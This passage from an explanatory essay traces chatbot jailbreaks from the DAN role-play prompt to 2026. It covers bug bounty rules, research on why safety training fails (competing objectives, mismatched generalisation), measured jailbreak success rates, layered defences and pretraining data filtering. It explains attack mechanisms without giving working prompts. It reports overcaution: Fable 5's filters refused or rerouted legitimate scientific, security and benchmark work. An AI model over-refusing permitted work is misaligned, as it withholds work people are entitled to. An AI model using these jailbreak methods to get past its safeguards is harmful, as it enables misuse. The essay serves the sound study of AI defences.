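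But a report can be worth paying for even if it doesn't lead to a complete fix. OpenAI said reports on the separate form would help its researchers improve the model, and Motherboard had seen Kumar's jailbreak weaken within a week. The difficulty of fixing jailbreaks is a good reason to pay only for reports of new kinds, but a weaker reason to pay for none.

The scheme also forbade researchers from publishing the flaws they submitted. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, told TechTarget that this was "shortsighted" because flaws that OpenAI chose not to fix could still endanger the public. Her criticism was about the flaws the scheme covered, so it doesn't show that OpenAI should have included jailbreaks. Under the same rule, a bounty for jailbreaks would have prevented people like Albert, who wanted to publish what they found, from publishing any jailbreaks they submitted.

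### Which jailbreaks OpenAI pays for now

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second scheme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for risks that are not ordinary security flaws. It covers, for example, hidden text that takes over a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information, provided the attack works at least half the time. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, put the top reward at $7,500. Jailbreaks remain outside the scheme, and OpenAI won't pay for results such as rude language or information that a search engine can easily find. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix.

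OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks privately. For GPT-5, it offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, in this case a single prompt that gets the model to answer all ten of OpenAI's test questions on biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount for a universal jailbreak covering five biology questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the biology programme permanent and raised the reward to $50,000. Researchers must apply to take part and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

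These rules suggest that OpenAI ranks jailbreaks by how much harm they could do. If so, most of what made DAN newsworthy would earn nothing today. The slurs and invented conspiracies broke OpenAI's content policy, but they gave users no new dangerous ability. The instructions Pero watched a jailbroken ChatGPT produce for Inverse would be more likely to qualify, though OpenAI could still reject them if they were easy to find online.

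OpenAI seems to pay for jailbreaks when the possible harm is very great and success is easy to verify. Its 2023 rules excluded dangerous jailbreaks along with trivial ones, and even now a harmful jailbreak needs a discrete fix to qualify for the exception. OpenAI said it took the kind of content Motherboard's reporter found "very seriously", yet a similar report today might not meet that requirement. Success is easy to verify in the biology programme because OpenAI set the questions in advance and can check whether one prompt defeats them all. Anthropic uses a similar test and offers up to $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*.

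Critics worry that restrictions like these discourage people from reporting what they find. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* objects that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty was narrow and open only to approved applicants, and that the company doesn't disclose which reports it has accepted or why. Without that information, a researcher who finds a serious jailbreak in another field can't easily judge whether it is worth reporting.

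The lack of a reward may not be the main obstacle, since jailbreakers produced plenty of prompts in 2023 without pay. It more likely affected where they took their results, because a post on Reddit or Jailbreak Chat at least brought attention. A bounty could have drawn some of them towards private reporting, but this is an inference from incentives, and the number of jailbreaks that OpenAI missed is unknown.

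According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), the risk of losing their accounts or facing legal action also deters researchers. The paper proposes that companies protect good-faith research into every kind of output their policies prohibit, and that they not be the sole judges of good faith. In 2023, an OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models, but that it would warn or suspend users who kept entering prompts that violated its policies, and might ban them. Testing a jailbreak properly requires entering such prompts many times, so careful testers could look like users who persistently break the rules.

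## Whether safety training can be made to hold

Bug bounties and patches deal with jailbreaks one at a time. Yacine Jernite, then the Machine Learning and Society Lead at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, doubted that such repairs could ever be enough. In Motherboard's February 2023 article on DAN, he said the prompt showed that "post-hoc interventions" for safety, which developers make after a model has learned from its data, are "inherently limited". If a model learns from text full of social biases and toxic content, he said, it is hard to keep that content out of its responses.

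Jernite said other people were trying to create training data without examples of people being abusive, but that this was "much more onerous, and much more expensive". He thought companies had to decide whether they cared more about impressive outputs they could sell or about a model built from the beginning to be helpful and safe.

His argument bears on three claims that need different evidence: that developers can patch known jailbreaks, that people can always find new ones, and that better training data would fix the problem. A developer could patch every jailbreak it hears about and still face new ones, and these could keep appearing even in a model trained on no abusive text.

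### Why safety training fails

Later in 2023, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. One is competing objectives. A chatbot learns to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. DAN is one of the paper's examples. The prompt contained many detailed instructions for playing the character, so refusing meant disobeying instructions ChatGPT had been trained to follow. Once an answer had begun in DAN's voice, the text was also unlikely to continue with a refusal.

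The other reason is mismatched generalisation, in which pre-training has taught a model to understand requests in forms that its safety training never covered.

Attacks built on these two ideas got GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, to answer nearly all the harmful requests the researchers tried. This supports their explanation only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published enough about their models for outsiders to check what happened inside them.

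Unlike Jernite, Wei and colleagues thought competing objectives probably came from what the training rewards, rather than from the data or the size of the model. In the method behind GPT-4, even safety training penalises a model for moving too far from what it learned in pre-training. Neither cleaner data nor larger models would remove that conflict. Larger models could also make mismatched generalisation worse, since GPT-4 could follow some disguised requests that GPT-3.5 did not understand.

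Their main remedy was "safety-capability parity", the principle that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that runs on a weaker model may miss a harmful request that it can't understand. Jernite wanted to keep harmful material out of the model, whereas this remedy strengthens the safeguards around a model that may still be capable of harm. The researchers come closest to Jernite's position when they suggest that developers may have to build in human values from pre-training onwards.

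### What a year of jailbreaks could do

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the effectiveness of jailbreaks that people shared online. They collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. About 79% of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once, which fits Motherboard's description of the jailbreakers as amateurs.

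The researchers sorted the jailbreaks into groups with similar wording and chose five from each of the 11 largest groups, one of which contained the original DAN and its close variants. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They asked every question five times with each of the 55 jailbreaks, for a total of 107,250 test samples.

GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the forbidden questions without a jailbreak. With a jailbreak it answered 68.5% on average, and with the most effective one 99.8%. The forbidden questions covered everything from fraud to writing campaign emails, so these high attack success rates don't necessarily mean that ChatGPT had hardly any guardrails. The table gives results for some of the scenarios.

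| Share of questions answered, according to Shen and colleagues | GPT-3.5, no jailbreak | GPT-3.5, average jailbreak | GPT-4, no jailbreak | GPT-4, average jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 1.3% | 54.4% |
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% | 9.3% | 62.3% |
| Malicious software | 8.7% | 64.0% | 7.3% | 56.8% |
| Hate speech | 13.3% | 58.7% | 24.0% | 51.2% |
| Legal opinion | 78.0% | 77.9% | 80.0% | 83.6% |
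| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | 97.3% | 91.0% |
| All 13 scenarios | 41.0% | 68.5% | 44.2% | 68.5% |

The mild scenarios raise the overall answer rate without a jailbreak, which hides much of the jailbreaks' effect. GPT-3.5 answered almost every question about political lobbying when asked directly. It answered fewer with a jailbreak because some of the prompts suited the questions so badly that it refused. In six more serious scenarios (illegal activity, hate speech, malicious software, physical harm, fraud and privacy violations), it answered about 9% of the questions without a jailbreak and about 60% with an average one. Safety training therefore worked fairly well on these questions until someone added a jailbreak.

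Soon after GPT-4's release, Alex Albert told Vice that the model no longer allowed role-play jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues' tests of the version released that March provide a check on his claim. Jailbreaks succeeded as often on average as they did with GPT-3.5, and the most effective prompt succeeded 99.9% of the time. Role play was a common strategy in the jailbreaks they had collected.

Wei and colleagues tested role play more directly, with four popular prompts from Albert's website. On GPT-4, one prompt failed on every request, and the other three worked on at least half, though less often than on GPT-3.5. Albert was right that GPT-4 resisted some role-play jailbreaks better, but "no longer allows" was too strong. He may have been describing older prompts, since the researchers chose theirs in April, after jailbreakers had a month to adapt.

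### What a patch fixed in 2023

Shen and colleagues also ran the 55 jailbreaks on later versions of GPT-3.5. In June 2023 their average success rate was still 67.1%. In the 6 November version it was 10.3%, and 39 of the 55 worked less than 10% of the time. OpenAI could stop known jailbreaks, but it took longer than Motherboard's phrase "arms race" suggests. However, the researchers tested the versions OpenAI supplied to software developers, and the ChatGPT website may have changed on a different schedule.

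The November version answered about as many forbidden questions without a jailbreak as earlier versions had. It refused even harmless questions, such as the sum of 1 and 1, when the researchers combined them with jailbreaks that no longer worked. OpenAI seems to have made the system recognise the jailbreaks themselves, rather than improving its judgement of the questions.

Claude v1.3 behaved similarly. It resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play, but it also refused a harmless request made with those prompts. It remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

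The most effective jailbreak's success rate had dropped to 47.7% on the November version of GPT-3.5, but rewording raised the best result to as much as 85.7%. The average success rate recovered less, to 38.8% at most, so the patch still made a typical jailbreak much less useful. The patch also missed some obscure jailbreaks, and three in a sample of 129 from outside the main groups still worked more than 80% of the time.

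Separate filters added little protection in these tests. The researchers tried three with GPT-3.5, and the best, OpenAI's own, reduced the average success rate by only 9.1 percentage points, though it reduced the rate for the most effective prompt by 43.1 points.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes now

These results describe models from 2023, and developers have since built much stronger guardrails around some of their models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the difference by having experts attack models in partnership with the companies that make them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert found a universal jailbreak for each, but this took 10 minutes for the earlier model, using a publicly known weakness, and more than 7 hours for the later one, which required a new attack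 and about 40 times as much effort.

Both tests concerned biological misuse, which is one of the most heavily defended areas. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the time needed for a jailbreak at about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of better protection against the slurs and conspiracy theories that made DAN famous. Protection also differs between companies, and basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent models.

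AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. This is strong evidence that experts can keep finding new ones, though it can't prove that they always will. In practice, how long a jailbreak takes to find may matter more than whether experts can always find one. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts, and delays give governments and companies time to prepare before dangerous abilities become widely available. But the hours experts have needed so far may be a poor guide to the effort future attacks will require, because in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

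The prediction that larger models would not solve the problem has held up well. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. It attributed most of the variation to the effort companies put into their defences. A newer model isn't necessarily safer either. Anthropic reported in a recent system card that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with human misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

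Much of the recent progress has come from layering defenses. A company may train the model to refuse, have separate models monitor the conversation, and look for universal jailbreaks so that it can fix them quickly. An attacker then has to get past every layer with the same request.

Anthropic added an unusual safeguard in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5, the version for general use, passes certain requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). These include some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to use the model's answers to train another model. Because Opus 4.8 is less capable, it can do less damage if it answers when it shouldn't. But a filter still has to recognise the risky request first,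 which is the problem that safety-capability parity is meant to solve.

The filters also catch legitimate work. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and might reroute some scientific and security tasks. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the rerouting rate was 100%. Jernite had expected companies to choose between impressive outputs and safety when they prepared their data, and Anthropic faced much the same choice when it set its filters.

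Within weeks the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) reported that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak. The model was back by early July with a new filter, which ThreatCluster said blocked more than 99% of attempts to exploit the weakness. Like the results for GPT-3.5 in November 2023, that figure measures resistance only to a known attack.

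The dispute was partly about what should count as a serious jailbreak. Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks when it restored Fable 5, on the grounds that some unlock only minor bad behaviour and others a wide range of harmful outputs. Early reporters on DAN had no such scale, and used "jailbreak" both for making a chatbot swear and for getting it to give dangerous instructions.

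Independent tests in mid-2026 found large differences between companies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four models, defined as one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. It found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

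AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to the launch, according to a summary of OpenAI's July 2026 system card by Penligent, a security company. Some took only hours, but AISI had extensive access that ordinary users lack. This is compatible with FAR.AI's result, because FAR.AI's software mostly recombined known techniques, and a model can withstand the jailbreaks in circulation and still fail against experts who know more about its defences. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) similarly found that fixed disguises almost always failed and that most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's replies.

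### Whether cleaner data would cure the fault

These guardrails protect only models that stay on a company's own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, cheaply train away its refusals and switch off any separate filters, and the developer can't patch the copies. Jernite's case for better data is strongest for these models. The research group EleutherAI made a similar argument in 2025, calling refusal training and input filters "fragile".

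In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), researchers at EleutherAI and AISI, tested the alternative by training several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats removed. They used a list of keywords to find suspicious documents. In one version of the filter, a small model then checked some of those documents and kept the harmless ones in the training data.

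The filtered models knew much less about the removed subject, and on one of the two main tests they did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The ignorance also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier post-training safeguards had withstood less than a tenth as much.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the conversation, as it might after a web search. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material helped prevent this. No combination of defences held when the researchers both supplied the information and trained the model further.

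The results are less encouraging for the content Jernite discussed. O'Brien and colleagues describe two earlier studies that removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on models from one of those studies and found no consistent benefit from filtering.

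They suggest the difference is between knowledge and behaviour. Detailed facts about a pathogen appear in a small share of documents, and a model that never reads them can't easily work them out. Insulting people or going along with a harmful request doesn't require such precise knowledge, so a model may learn to do it from text that looks harmless. Some researchers also think a model must see toxic text to learn to recognise and avoid it.

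If this is right, removing bad text would do more to stop a chatbot explaining how to make a weapon than to stop it playing a bigot. It is still a hypothesis, and the evidence comes from small models. The evidence also does not fully test Jernite's proposal, because he spoke of creating suitable data, which could include adding good examples as well as leaving out bad ones.

He also seems to have overestimated the cost, at least for filtering. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. In an Anthropic study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The model's accuracy on a test of harmful abilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing, and it kept its useful abilities.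 Writing or carefully selecting an entire body of training text would cost far more than either filter.

Besides requiring computing power, filtering can remove too much. The stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed more than 8% of the documents, many of which were probably harmless. O'Brien and colleagues warn that such losses could affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

It is also uncertain how long the protection lasts. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective in open-weight models of proteins, but "not necessarily durable" against further training. Scale AI and its research partners likewise found that harmful knowledge may persist in biological models after filtering, and that common techniques can recover it. These models learn from biological sequences rather than ordinary text, so the results may not carry over to chatbots. If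 a training-data filter misses something, the developer may have to repeat the pre-training to remove it properly, whereas Anthropic put a new filter in front of Fable 5 within weeks.
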